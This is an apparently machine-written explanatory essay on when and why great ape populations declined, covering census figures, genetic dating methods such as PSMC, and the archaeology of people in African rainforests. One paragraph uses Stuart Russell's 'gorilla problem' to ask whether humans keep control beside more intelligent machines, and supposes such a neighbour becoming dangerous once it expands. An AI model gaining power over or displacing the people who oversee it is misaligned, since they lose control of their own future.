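# When great apes declined, and whether human cognition or human expansion explains it

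## What is the claim about apes and people?

Conservation biologists use "great apes" to mean the chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas of Africa and the orangutans of Borneo and Sumatra, but not humans. These apes are the closest living relatives of humans, and all seven species are at risk of extinction. Mitani, Abwe and colleagues, in *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes to policy*, name habitat loss, hunting and disease as the main threats. People clear the forest, hunt the apes and pass on many of the infections.

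Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, and people have lived near apes for at least that long, yet the steepest measured falls in ape numbers are recent. The review *Human-Borne Pathogens* puts the chimpanzee population at around 1 million in the early twentieth century and at 172,000 to 300,000 today. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, according to earlier work cited by Hadi, Siregar and colleagues in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*. Nobody surveyed wild apes systematically before the twentieth century, so any earlier declines went unmeasured, and the early twentieth-century figure for chimpanzees is itself a rough estimate.

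Some readers of this record conclude that danger to a weaker species follows the dominant species' numbers and economy, and that its lead in intelligence matters much less. That conclusion rests on three propositions:

1. Coexistence: people with mental capacities like those of people today lived alongside great apes for tens of thousands of years, and the apes held on.
2. Late decline: ape numbers began to fall steeply only in the twentieth century.
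3. Scale as the cause: the danger to apes therefore came from the growth of human populations and economies, and not from human cognition.

Either proposition could be false while the other is true. The coexistence proposition is false if people and apes lived on the same continent but rarely in the same forests, because apes that rarely met people are little evidence of whether apes can live beside them. The late-decline proposition is false if apes had already lost much of their number or range before anyone counted them. *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images* mentions in passing that orangutans once lived as far north as southern China and as far south as Java, which gives some reason to suspect an early loss. Such a loss would not refute the coexistence proposition, because the orangutans of Borneo and Sumatra did survive beside people.

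The causal proposition can be false even if the other two are true. It relies on the reasoning that something constant cannot explain the timing of a change. That is correct, but a constant can still be part of the cause. If only a species with human mental capacities could have grown to eight billion members equipped with shotguns and chainsaws, then cognition helped to cause the decline after a long delay. The causal proposition could also be true while the late-decline proposition is false. If ape populations collapsed after farming spread thousands of years ago, the decline would be early but would still follow changes in human numbers and tools.

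People ask the question largely because of an argument about artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep control of their future alongside machines more intelligent than they are, as gorillas did not alongside humans. He calls this the "gorilla problem". Shah's version, in *Can We Really Control AI?* (2024), begins with a physical comparison: a gorilla is far stronger than any weightlifter, yet human decisions determine whether gorillas survive. That version attributes humans' power over gorillas entirely to intelligence. If the three propositions hold, the warning changes, because a more intelligent neighbour might be tolerable until it multiplied and needed the land. However, Russell's question is about control, which the propositions about ape numbers do not address. Mountain gorillas have increased since the 1980s but depend on human decisions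 as much as ever.

### The seven species and their numbers

Chimpanzees have the widest range, from West Africa to the lakes of East Africa, though *Human-Borne Pathogens* reports that they have disappeared from four countries: Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo. Bonobos live only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the Congo River separates them from chimpanzees and gorillas. Surveys have covered only 30% of their historic range, according to State of the Apes' *Apes Overview*, so their total population is unknown and the usual figure is a minimum based on four strongholds.

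The two gorilla species live on either side of the Congo basin and differ in number, as van der Valk, Jensen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics*. Western gorillas are fairly numerous, apart from the Cross River subspecies on the border of Cameroon and Nigeria, which had fewer than 250 mature animals in 2014. Eastern gorillas are rare. Their two subspecies are Grauer's gorilla of eastern Congo, which has lost up to 80% of its population in two decades, and the mountain gorilla of the Virunga volcanoes and Bwindi forest. The mountain gorilla is the exception to the general decline. Its Virunga population fell to perhaps 250 in the 1980s and has since grown to about 600. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) gives 1,063 for the whole subspecies,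 from censuses in 2015 and 2018, and quotes a Ugandan official who expects a new census to show a further rise.

Published population estimates for Bornean orangutans differ by almost half. Taipei Times (2018) reported an International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) estimate of about 105,000 for 2016. It also quoted the conservationist Erik Meijaard, who estimated 75,000 to 100,000 and attributed the range to uncertainty about how many animals live in plantations and burned forest. Down To Earth's *Wildfires ravage 60% of Bornean orangutan habitat in Kalimantan, warns conservation group*, about the summer 2026 fires, gives a much lower number. The population sizes of the two Sumatran species are better known because Hadi and colleagues walked 208 transects across the full range of both.

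| Species | Estimated number in the wild | Date of the estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 172,000–300,000 | Recent, no single survey | *Human-Borne Pathogens* |
| Bonobo | At least 15,000–20,000 | 2016 | State of the Apes |
| Western gorilla | About 360,000 | Published 2024 | van der Valk and colleagues |
| Eastern gorilla | Possibly under 10,000 | Published 2024 | van der Valk and colleagues |
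| Bornean orangutan | 57,350 to about 105,000 | Figures quoted 2018–2026 | Down To Earth; Taipei Times |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 (10,949–12,518) | Surveys 2021–2023 | Hadi and colleagues |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 (645–792) | Surveys 2021–2023 | Hadi and colleagues |

Taking the highest figure in every row gives about 810,000 animals, or roughly one great ape for every ten thousand people.

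Several of these numbers are less certain than they look. The low end for chimpanzees is probably too low. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Sweeping Census Provides New Population Estimate For Western Chimpanzees* gives 52,800 for the western subspecies, and *Pan troglodytes ssp. troglodytes* (Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues, 2016) gives about 140,000 for the central one. Those two subspecies alone total about 192,800, and there are two more. Some local estimates are very imprecise. For western lowland gorillas in Angola, *African Great Ape Populations, by Range Country, 2000 and Most Recent Estimates* lists 1,652 animals, with a range from 1,174 to 13,311. The Tapanuli orangutan figure may already be out of date, because a cyclone struck the species' forest in November 2025, after the survey. Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026) cites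 a satellite-based analysis that found the storm may have killed around 58 of them, about one in twelve.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the method. Surveyors seldom see the apes, so they count the nests in which apes sleep. Hadi and colleagues divide the density of nests by the share of animals that build nests (0.89), the number of nests each builds in a day (1.8), and the number of days a nest lasts before it rots away. For how long nests last, they used values from 143 to 285 days depending on the forest, but a study at Batang Toru, the Tapanuli orangutan's main forest, had found about 500. Using that value throughout the hill forests would more than halve the estimate there, so the narrow interval around 716 may understate the uncertainty.

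All great apes breed slowly. A female orangutan usually bears one infant every seven or eight years, and the African apes breed only somewhat faster. People can therefore harm a population by killing or capturing even a small share of it each year. If a population could grow by 2% a year without hunting and hunters take 3%, it shrinks by 1% a year. Nobody would notice the change from one year to the next, but the population would halve in about seventy years and almost disappear in a thousand. These rates are only an illustration, but Mitani and colleagues also argue that even rudimentary hunting techniques can remove apes faster than they reproduce. A small human population with simple weapons could therefore have wiped out the apes in a forest without leaving any record of a steep decline.

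### The cognitive gap and the scale of expansion

The causal claim weighs the cognitive gap against the scale of expansion, and the result depends on how one defines them. The cognitive gap is the difference in inborn mental capacity between two species, here humans and apes. The scale of expansion consists of how many members the dominant species has, how much each member can take from the environment with its tools, and how much land and material each one uses.

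These parts of scale can grow separately. A village that acquires guns can take more apes even if its population stays the same. Government records from northern Sumatra, quoted by Mongabay, list 15 orangutans with air-rifle wounds between 2012 and 2024. People who never see an ape can also reduce ape numbers through what they consume. The Tripa peat swamp on Sumatra lost about half its forest between 2011 and 2023, mostly to oil palm, and its estimated orangutan population fell from 212 to 52. Hadi and colleagues had no permit to survey Tripa, so the 52 is a modelled estimate of how many orangutans would remain after that much forest loss, not a count.

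There is good evidence that the scale of human activity matters today. Lab Manager's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance* reports an Africa-wide study in which roads, human population density and GDP predicted the number of apes better than forest cover did. But comparing sites cannot test the effect of the cognitive gap, because people near a road in Gabon have the same inborn capacities as people far from one. Any effect of those capacities is the same at every site, so the comparison cannot detect it.

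The word "inborn" also biases the comparison. Human technique comes mostly from cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations as people learn from one another. A child of 40,000 years ago, raised today, would presumably learn to drive a bulldozer. On these definitions, the bulldozer belongs to scale, and the capacity to learn and add to what others know belongs to the cognitive gap. Someone who counts accumulated knowledge as part of a species' intelligence would say that human intelligence has grown enormously since the ice ages, and the puzzle about timing would mostly disappear. The narrower definition is still more useful, because inborn ability and accumulated knowledge changed at very different speeds.

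### When did people become cognitively modern?

"Cognitively modern" humans are *Homo sapiens* with mental capacities like those of people today. Every proposed date for their appearance falls in the Pleistocene, the period of repeated ice ages from 2.58 million to 11,700 years ago. Farming began in the Holocene, the warm period since then.

Anatomy suggests an early date, because fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, have faces much like those of living people, though the braincase is longer and lower. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz compared fossil braincases in 2018 and found that the rounded modern shape developed gradually, reaching its present range between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows how much that change in shape altered what the brain could do.

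Archaeologists look for behaviour that seems to require symbols, such as ornament and engraving, and they disagree about how quickly it appeared. Richard Klein has argued that the change was late and sudden, caused by a genetic mutation around 50,000 years ago that reorganised the brain but left no trace in the skull. The burst of art, ornaments and new tools that follows in the record, above all in Europe, supports his view. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that the European record is misleading, because modern humans arrived there late and brought old habits with them. McBrearty and Brooks found pigments, bone tools and long-distance transport of stone at scattered African sites over a much longer period. Engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa, roughly 75,000 years old, fit their account better than Klein's.

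Objects are poor evidence of inborn capacity. A craft survives only where enough people live close enough together to teach it, so a long stretch without beads may mean that people with fully modern minds lived in small, scattered groups. This makes a late date hard to prove and is one reason to treat 50,000 years as a minimum.

The date chosen for the origin of modern minds makes little difference for orangutans. *Homo sapiens* probably reached Southeast Asia less than 100,000 years ago, so coexistence there lasted some tens of thousands of years on any of these views. The date matters more in Africa, where coexistence lasted three thousand times as long as the century of measured decline if modern minds arose 300,000 years ago, and five hundred times as long if they arose 50,000 years ago. Even the shorter period is long enough for the coexistence proposition to hold.

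An early date for modern cognition complicates the claim, because modern humans would then have been present during older ape declines. Van der Valk and colleagues infer from gorilla genomes that gorilla populations began a continuous decline around 200,000 years ago. That was before people were cognitively modern if they became so 50,000 years ago, but if they were modern by 300,000 years ago, they were already in Africa when the decline began, and researchers would need to determine whether they contributed to it.

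## How are past ape numbers estimated?

Because nobody surveyed wild apes before the twentieth century, researchers infer earlier numbers from bones, DNA and the notes of people who hunted apes. These methods cover different periods and date events with different precision, which matters for any claim that apes declined faster after 1900 than before.

Fossil range maps go back furthest. Researchers plot every site that has produced ape bones or teeth, date the layers they came from, and compare the result with where apes live now. This is how we know that orangutans once lived in southern China and Java. But *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) describes the fossil record as too fragmentary to follow changes in numbers closely. The youngest tooth at a site shows that apes were still there at that date,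 but they may have survived for thousands of years more without leaving another. Acidic forest soils also destroy bone, so a lack of fossils is weak evidence that apes were absent, especially in Africa, where ape fossils are very rare. A map also shows only where apes lived, so it would stay the same if a species lost nine-tenths of its members throughout its range.

### What one genome records

An ape has two copies of its genome, one from each parent. If both copies of a short stretch of DNA are traced back through the ape's ancestors, the two lines eventually meet in a single ancestral copy, which geneticists call coalescence. The lines meet within fewer generations in a small population, because there are fewer ancestors to share. If *N* animals mate at random, the chance of meeting in any one generation is 1/(2*N*), and the average wait is 2*N* generations. For 10,000 animals with a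 generation of 25 years, the average wait is half a million years.

Geneticists estimate how long the wait was by counting mutations. If each copy gains mutations at a rate μ per site per generation, two copies that separated *T* generations ago differ at a fraction of about 2μ*T* of their sites. One stretch of the genome gives only one date, which chance affects heavily. But recombination, the shuffling of the two copies when an animal makes eggs or sperm, has broken the genome into hundreds of thousands of stretches with different histories, so a single animal provides a date for each.

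Li and Durbin (2011), in *Inference of human population history from individual whole-genome sequences*, built a method on this idea, the pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent (PSMC). In outline, the program works as follows:

1. It divides the genome into bins of 100 DNA letters and marks each bin in which the two copies differ.
2. It moves along the genome and estimates a coalescence date for each stretch from the local density of differences.
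3. It works out how often lines met in each period of the past.
4. It converts that rate into population size: frequent meetings mean a small population and rare meetings a large one.

van der Valk and colleagues used a newer version, beta-PSMC, to infer the gorilla decline that began around 200,000 years ago, and Bergman and colleagues ran PSMC on 139 species of large animals.

Li and Durbin tested PSMC on simulated human genomes whose history they knew. It estimated population sizes well between 20,000 and 3 million years ago, but it was poor at capturing sudden changes. When they simulated an instant fall in population from 12,000 to 1,200 at 100,000 years ago, PSMC spread the fall over several tens of thousands of years.

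Genomes hold little information about population size in recent millennia because few pairs of gene copies share an ancestor that recent. In a population of 10,000 with 25-year generations, an individual's two copies share an ancestor from the last 5,000 years across only about 1% of the genome, and from the last century across about 0.02%. If the population had crashed to 1,000 a century ago, the share for the last century would rise to about 0.2%, still far too little to measure. Adding genomes helps because more pairs of copies give more chances of finding a recent shared ancestor. *A practical introduction to sequentially Markovian coalescent methods for estimating demographic history* (Mather, Traves and Ho, 2019) reports that a version of the method for several genomes reaches to about 2,000 years ago in humans. Even that version cannot detect declines since the introduction of guns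 and chainsaws.

The dates also depend on the assumed mutation rate. Halving the rate doubles every date and every population size on the curve. Mather and colleagues surveyed 130 studies and found that 49 had used a human mutation rate, about half of them for animals that are not primates. Apes are more closely related to humans, so using a human rate should cause less error for them, but results still differ between analyses. Earlier PSMC studies showed western gorillas increasing about 40,000 years ago, whereas van der Valk and colleagues found a small increase at most.

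### Effective size and census size

A PSMC curve plots effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same genetic variation as the real one. This is different from the census size, which is the number of living individuals.

Effective size is usually smaller than census size because some animals leave many offspring and others none. With *M* breeding males and *F* breeding females, the standard formula gives an effective size of 4*MF*/(*M* + *F*). A hundred breeding animals, ten male and ninety female, have an effective size of only 36. This matters for gorillas because one male may father most of the infants in a group. *Historical sampling reveals dramatic demographic changes in western gorilla populations* (Thalmann, Wegmann and colleagues, 2011) estimated an effective size of 22,376 for western lowland gorillas, about a sixteenth of the present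 census estimate for the western species.

Census size and effective size can therefore decline by different amounts. If hunters mostly kill animals that would not have bred, the census size falls while the effective size hardly changes. If a few males begin to father all the young, the effective size falls even if the number of apes stays the same. Averaging over time can also make ape numbers look low for a whole period because of one short crash, since long-run effective size is a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. For example, a population that stays at 10,000 for nine generations and falls to 100 for one has an average effective size of about 920.

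The dates can differ too, because genetic variation disappears slowly. A common measure of variation is heterozygosity, the chance that an animal's two copies of the genome differ at a given place. A population of effective size *N* loses 1/(2*N*) of its heterozygosity each generation. At an effective size of 250, that is 0.2% a generation, or about 1% in a century. If people killed nearly all the apes in a large forest within a hundred years, the few hundred survivors could still carry most of the original population's variation.

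Estimates of effective size vary widely, even for one population at one time. Thalmann and colleagues applied five methods to the same samples of Cross River gorillas and obtained values from 221 to 1,626, though only 200 to 300 of these gorillas were alive. The researchers suspect that the methods' assumptions, such as random mating, fit gorillas badly.

### Dating a bottleneck from many animals

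A bottleneck is a sharp fall in population size that leaves a trace in the survivors' genes. Researchers usually date a recent bottleneck by comparing many animals at a few microsatellites, which are places in the genome where a short sequence repeats and the number of repeats often changes through mutation. Dung contains enough DNA for this, so researchers don't need to catch the apes. According to *PSMC-FAC*, a recent paper on PSMC, microsatellites are informative mainly about the last few thousand years.

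Sharma, Arora and colleagues (2012), in *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans*, estimated past numbers from the DNA of 126 orangutans. They used 12 microsatellites, which are stretches of repeated DNA that vary in length between individuals. Their model assumes that the population was stable until *T* generations ago, then shrank to its present size. A computer tries many combinations of past size, present size, mutation rate and *T*, and calculates how well each one explains the repeat lengths in the living animals. A collapse tends to leave few different lengths, with gaps between them, because the survivors carry a small random sample of the variants in the original population. The method gives a range of plausible dates for the start of the decline, and the range is often wide.

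Those dates are in generations, and converting them to years requires a generation length. The same genetic evidence of a bottleneck 100 generations ago would date it to 800 years ago if a generation is 8 years, and to 2,500 years ago if it is 25. Both lengths appear in the orangutan literature. Females on one Bornean floodplain first give birth at 8, but the conversion needs the average age of parents, which is closer to 25. Sharma and colleagues used both lengths, and their median dates for the Bornean sites ranged from 358 to 1,499 years ago with the shorter one and from 1,188 to 4,685 years ago with the longer one.

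The model also allows for only one decline. If there were two, it tends to return a date somewhere between them. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of African elephants, whose numbers fell about 4,000 years ago and again during heavy poaching in the 1970s. The model dated the decline to about 2,500 years ago, which matches neither.

The prior also limits these estimates. It is the range of values that researchers treat as possible before they look at the data, with a weight on each, and a model cannot produce a date outside it. For the Cross River gorillas, Thalmann and colleagues allowed the bottleneck to begin between 10 and 316 generations ago, which is between 200 and about 6,300 years ago with their generation of 20 years. Their best estimate was 320 years ago, with a 95% interval from 200 to 2,825, and the lower end of that interval is the lower limit of the prior. Even if the whole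 decline had happened in the twentieth century, the estimate for its start would still have been at least 200 years ago.

The same study capped the present effective size at 300 because fewer than 300 gorillas were alive. Thalmann and colleagues attribute the close match between their effective size of 271 and the census to a recent, severe bottleneck. The cap guaranteed part of that match, but three of their other estimates, made without the cap, also fell between 221 and 276.

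Wide priors avoid this problem but have a milder one, which is that weak data move the estimate less far from the centre of the prior. Sharma and colleagues centred their prior for the date on 100,000 years ago and made it broad enough to include almost any date, and the data moved the estimate to the last few thousand years. *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans* (Goossens, Chikhi and colleagues, 2006) had reported a recent collapse in north-eastern Borneo, using 14 microsatellites. Sharma and colleagues reanalysed one of the same populations with 12 and got a wider range of dates that leaned towards older events.

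### How population structure imitates a bottleneck

PSMC and most bottleneck models assume that any animal can mate with any other. But apes live in groups, and rivers and mountains separate neighbouring populations. The common ancestor of two gene copies found in different forests must have lived before at least one of their lineages moved, so coalescence dates depend on movement as well as population size.

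Suppose 10,000 apes live in 20 forests of 500 each, the numbers never change, and an ape occasionally moves from one forest to another. In recent generations, the ancestral lines of the two copies of a stretch of DNA in one living ape are usually in the same forest, so they meet as often as they would in a population of 500. In some pairs, one line leads to an immigrant from another forest before the two meet. Those pairs can't meet until both lines are in the same forest again, and they take at least as long to meet as pairs in a single population of 10,000. PSMC would turn these meeting dates into a curve that falls from 10,000 or more in the distant past to about 500 near the present, a decline of 95% or more, even though the population's size never changed.

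A single genome cannot show whether a population changed in size or was divided into subpopulations. *The IICR and the non-stationary structured coalescent* describes a proof that for every structured population, a randomly mating population with some history of size changes would have exactly the same distribution of coalescence times for two gene copies. In practice, structure is often mistaken for a change in size. *The Confounding Effect of Population Structure on Bayesian Skyline Plot Inferences* tested a related method on simulated populations of constant size, and samples from a single locality showed a false decline at every level of migration simulated.

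Social groups can also make a constant population appear to have grown. *Effects of Social Structure on Effective Population Size Change Estimates* (Parreira, Gopalakrishnan and Chikhi, 2025) simulated constant populations with several mating systems and found both false bottlenecks and false expansions. False expansions are more dangerous for conservation because they can hide a real collapse.

Part of the apparent gorilla decline may be the result of one population splitting in two. Van der Valk and colleagues estimate that eastern and western gorillas stopped exchanging genes 150,000 to 180,000 years ago, not long after the apparent decline begins. After a split, each population has a smaller effective size than the original, even if the total number of animals stays the same.

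Researchers can reduce the problem by sampling animals from many places instead of one. When Sharma and colleagues pooled orangutans from different sites, the medians implied a roughly 3- to 20-fold decline, compared with 35- to 111-fold for single sites. They reasonably conclude that structure does not explain the whole decline, but it seems to explain much of it. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) instead includes structure in the model itself, as one ancestral population that splits and later rejoins. Ape populations have probably split and mixed in more complicated ways.

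### Museum specimens, travellers' records and nests

Museum specimens let researchers compare apes that died a century ago more directly with apes alive now. Thalmann and colleagues extracted DNA from the tooth roots of Cross River gorillas that collectors had brought to Berlin in the early 1900s. Of 35 specimens, 14 gave usable results at eight microsatellites, and the team compared them with 71 living gorillas. Average expected heterozygosity was 0.701 in the old sample and 0.679 in the modern one. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they drew 14 modern gorillas at random 10,000 times. In 10.6% of the draws, the modern gorillas were at least as variable as the museum ones, so the result is suggestive at best. Even a severe decline would be expected to produce only a small difference, because a century is about five gorilla generations and little variation is lost in that time.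 Old DNA also breaks into fragments, so a laboratory may detect only one of an animal's two variants and so underestimate past diversity.

Travellers' records provide direct observations of apes. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* (Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues, 2010) uses accounts of 77 expeditions and surveys in Borneo, from nineteenth-century collectors to recent fieldworkers. It divides the number of orangutans each party saw or shot by the number of days the party spent there, and fits a trend to the parties that met at least one. The fitted rate falls from 0.51 orangutans a day in 1850 to 0.08 in 2005, or from about one every two days to one every thirteen.

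The sixfold decline in encounters may overstate the fall in population. Collectors went where orangutans were plentiful and seldom wrote about trips that failed. Orangutans may have become warier. If they gather in larger parties when they are common, encounters fall faster than numbers do. Modern surveyors often look for nests and may miss the animals. Meijaard and colleagues checked this last point with nine recent surveys whose teams had searched quietly for orangutans. They found an encounter rate of 0.18 a day, which reduces the decline in encounters to about threefold.

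The trend line assumes that the encounter rate fell by the same percentage every year, which works out at about 1.2%. A decline that was slow until 1950 and steep afterwards would produce much the same line, so the fitted figures for 1850 and 2005 cannot show when the decline sped up.

Estimates of present ape numbers come mainly from nest counts. Caroline Tutin and Michel Fernandez used them to survey gorillas and chimpanzees across Gabon in the early 1980s, and few large surveys are older. As with the Tapanuli orangutan, the result depends heavily on how long researchers assume nests last. An error in that value cancels out when they compare two surveys of the same forest, as long as nests rot at the same speed in both. If nests rot faster before the later survey because of a run of wet years, the apes will seem to have declined. A forest can also look occupied for months after hunters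 have killed its apes, because the nests remain.

### The change of instrument

None of these methods covers both the Pleistocene and the twentieth century. A graph of ape numbers over 100,000 years therefore has to join a PSMC curve to another kind of estimate, and the apparent speed of decline changes most at the join.

Li and Durbin's simulated crash shows how large the effect can be. A population that falls by nine-tenths within a century shrinks by about 2.3% a year. If PSMC spreads that fall over 30,000 years, the curve shows a decline of less than 0.01% a year, roughly 300 times slower. If two identical crashes happened, one 100,000 years ago and one in the twentieth century, the first would look like a gentle slope and the second like a steep drop. A crash followed by a quick recovery might not appear on the older part of the graph at all.

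Present estimates of chimpanzee numbers are based largely on nest surveys, but the early twentieth-century estimate is not. The difference between them therefore includes any error in the early guess.

The recent declines are still real. The collapse of Grauer's gorillas, for example, happened well within the period of field surveys, so the blurring of ancient events does not affect it. But the change from genetic estimates to field surveys weakens the claim that nothing similar happened before. Comparing how far populations fell is safer than comparing how fast, because PSMC usually preserves the depth of a lasting decline even when it blurs the speed. A gap remains between about 10,000 years ago, where the gorilla curves end, and the first travellers' records. Bottleneck models are the main genetic evidence for this period, which includes the whole spread of farming.

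| Method | Period covered | Kind of decline it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil range maps | Millions of years ago to the recent past, with large gaps | A fall in numbers that leaves the range unchanged; losses where bones do not survive |
| PSMC from one genome | About 10,000–20,000 to 2–3 million years ago | Anything in the last several thousand years; a short crash with a quick recovery |
| Bottleneck models from many animals | Roughly the last few hundred to few thousand years | A decline outside the dates the prior allows; the separate steps of a repeated decline |
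| Museum and living samples | About the last 100–150 years | A steep fall too recent to have removed much genetic variation; anything before the specimens |
| Historical encounter rates | About 1850 to the present, for Bornean orangutans | Anything before the first written records; losses in places where collectors did not go |
| Nest counts | Mainly the 1980s to the present | Anything before the first survey; deaths in the last few months, while old nests still stand |

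## How long have people shared forests with apes, and in what numbers?

People can live near apes for a long time without putting much pressure on them. Human numbers, tools and demand for forest resources changed at different times. Archaeologists know far more about when people were present than about how many there were.

### Bété I and the Stone Age

Until 2025, the oldest secure evidence of people living in African rainforest was about 18,000 years old. Archaeologists had found older stone tools in places that are rainforest today, but the people who left them may not have lived in forest, because much of the present forest belt of West and Central Africa was savanna and grassland during the last ice age (Malhi, Adu-Bredu and colleagues, 2013, *African rainforests*).

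In *Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago*, Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues (2025) moved the date for people living in these forests back more than eightfold. Their site, Bété I, lay in a quarry about 20 km north of Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire. An Ivorian and Russian team had dug a deep trench there between 1982 and 1993 and found many stone tools, but had no reliable dates for them. In 2020 the new team cut back the upper part of the trench and took sediment samples.

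The soil had preserved no bone, so the researchers dated the quartz grains around the tools. Natural radioactivity in the ground slowly traps electrons in flaws in the quartz, and sunlight releases them, so they build up only while a grain is buried. Dividing the total radiation dose since burial by the yearly dose gives the time since the grain was covered. Optically stimulated luminescence measures the trapped electrons by shining light on the grains and recording how much they glow, while electron spin resonance uses microwaves in a magnetic field. Luminescence dated the level of the deepest tools to 146,000 years ago, give or take 9,000. Electron spin resonance gave an older date, but its margin of error was wide enough for the two to agree.

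Most of the phytoliths (microscopic grains of silica that form inside plants) in the same sediment came from trees and shrubs. Grasses contributed at most 18%, although they usually leave more phytoliths than trees do. The pollen in the sediment came from species of rainforest, riverbank and swamp forest. One sample also contained pieces of anther, the part of a flower that carries pollen, from oil palm and a rainforest tree called *Hunteria*. These pieces suggest that whole flowers fell on the spot, whereas wind can carry pollen a long way.

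Nobody can repeat the work at Bété I, because the original tools disappeared during the civil war of 2011 and quarrying destroyed the site soon after the team's visit. There are no human fossils, so Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the tools to *Homo sapiens* because of their age. Without ape bones, the site can show only that people lived in the kind of forest that West African chimpanzees use today.

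The excavation also provides very little evidence of how many people there were. The excavators recovered 1,032 stone artefacts from the layer that runs from about 150,000 to 55,000 years ago, or roughly one for every ninety years. A trench samples only a tiny part of a landscape, so we can't estimate the population from this count. Ben Arous and colleagues describe the occupation as persistent, but a few families who came back now and then could have left the same remains as a larger group that stayed.

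In the Congo Basin, where most gorillas and all bonobos live, the evidence for modern humans begins later. *Social ties in the Congo Basin* puts their earliest presence at 40,000 years ago or more, with signs of continued occupation since before the coldest part of the last ice age. Those people lived in a mosaic of forest, woodland and savanna. The later date helps the coexistence proposition, because even someone who believes that modern minds appeared only 50,000 years ago, and so discounts the toolmakers of Bété I, must accept that at least some of the early inhabitants of the Congo Basin had modern minds.

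### Farmers and iron

Radiocarbon dates give a rough idea of how the number of people changed over the last 5,000 years. Oslisly, White and colleagues (2013), in *Climatic and cultural changes in the west Congo Basin forests*, collected 586 dates from 328 sites between southern Cameroon and the western part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). They assume that more dates mean more people. Only 33 of the dates, or about two per century, belong to the Late Stone Age, which ended there about 3,500 years ago. The Iron Age has 456, or about sixteen per century.

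The real difference in population was probably smaller. Oslisly and colleagues point out that people who smelt iron leave far more datable charcoal than hunters who move camp. Two-thirds of the sites are in the mixed forest and savanna, where erosion exposes remains, and most of those in dense forest were found through the construction of roads, pipelines or dams. Even so, Oslisly and colleagues conclude that Stone Age settlements in the forest were few and widely scattered.

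Around 3,500 years ago, newcomers with pottery and polished stone hoes began to build small hilltop villages and clear plots by slash and burn. Many of these early farmers probably spoke Bantu languages, a family of more than 500 languages that spread from the border of Nigeria and Cameroon across most of the southern half of Africa. The languages spread mainly because people moved, and the rainforest lay directly on their route.

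In *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route*, Koile, Greenhill and colleagues (2022) used language differences to estimate when Bantu speakers crossed the rainforest. Languages share fewer inherited words the longer they have been separated. The team compared basic vocabulary from 419 languages, built a family tree, and set its timescale with a few archaeological dates. They then modelled how speakers would have moved to bring each language to its present location. They found strong support for a route through the interior rather than along the coast, and estimated that the migration happened about 4,400 years ago, long before a drier climate opened a corridor of savanna through the forest around 2,500 years ago.

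The figure of 4,400 years dates an early split in the Bantu family. Koile and colleagues treat a later split as the crossing itself, and date it to 3,890 years ago, with a range from 3,590 to 4,370. They also acknowledge that archaeologists have found almost nothing in the interior from before 2,500 years ago. Either the first farmers there were too few to leave much trace, or the model's date for their arrival is too early. Either way, few farmers lived near the apes of the central Congo Basin until about 2,500 years ago.

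Iron smelting came next. Its oldest remains in the region, at Oliga in southern Cameroon, date to about 2,800 years ago, and the craft spread south over the following nine centuries. Iron axes made it easier to clear forest, and the furnaces consumed large amounts of charcoal, but this does not show how apes were affected. The number of sites rose quickly from 2,600 years ago. Oslisly and colleagues place the peak at 1,900 years ago in their results but extend the growth to about 1,600 years ago in their discussion, so the date of the peak is uncertain by a few centuries.

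### The population collapse after 400 CE

After that, people seem to have vanished from much of the forest. Oslisly and colleagues found a steep drop in dates between 1,600 and 1,000 years ago, and no dates between 1,300 and 900 years ago from the forest interior of southern Cameroon, northern Gabon and northern Congo.

Dirk Seidensticker and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Population collapse in Congo rainforest from 400 CE urges reassessment of the Bantu Expansion* (2021). They compiled 1,149 radiocarbon dates from 726 sites across the Congo rainforest and the land around it, and linked them to 115 pottery styles. Human activity was high from 800 BCE to 400 CE, collapsed between 400 and 600 CE, and rose again from about 1000 CE. A gap in radiocarbon dates may only mean that nothing from that period has been dated, whereas a break in pottery styles suggests that the potters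 had gone. Oslisly and colleagues noticed the same kind of break in central Gabon, where later smiths built different furnaces and later potters used different decoration.

Seidensticker and colleagues suspect a long epidemic, but nobody has found direct proof. Genetic evidence fits the idea that new people resettled the forest. *Dense sampling of ethnic groups within African countries reveals fine-scale genetic structure* reports patterns of mixed ancestry consistent with several waves of Bantu expansion. If many of today's languages arrived with a later wave, the language tree is a less reliable guide to the first wave.

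Archaeologists may have missed small groups of people who stayed, since dense vegetation hides sites. But it seems unlikely that they missed enough people to cancel out the collapse, because the same surveys found plenty of sites from before and after it.

### The nineteenth-century abandonment

The second wave of ironworkers peaked around 500 years ago, and then the Atlantic slave trade began to displace people. Oslisly and colleagues cite an estimate that slavers took 18,000 people from the coast of Gabon, which had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants. Farther inland, the trade instead brought people into the forest. Morin-Rivat, Fayolle and colleagues (2017), in *Present-day central African forest is a legacy of the 19th century*, describe how slave raiders from northern Cameroon drove other groups south into the Sangha River Interval, a belt of forest some 400 km wide where Cameroon, the Central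 African Republic and the Republic of the Congo meet. Most of the artefacts found there date from 1600 to 1800. The area is still important habitat for gorillas and chimpanzees.

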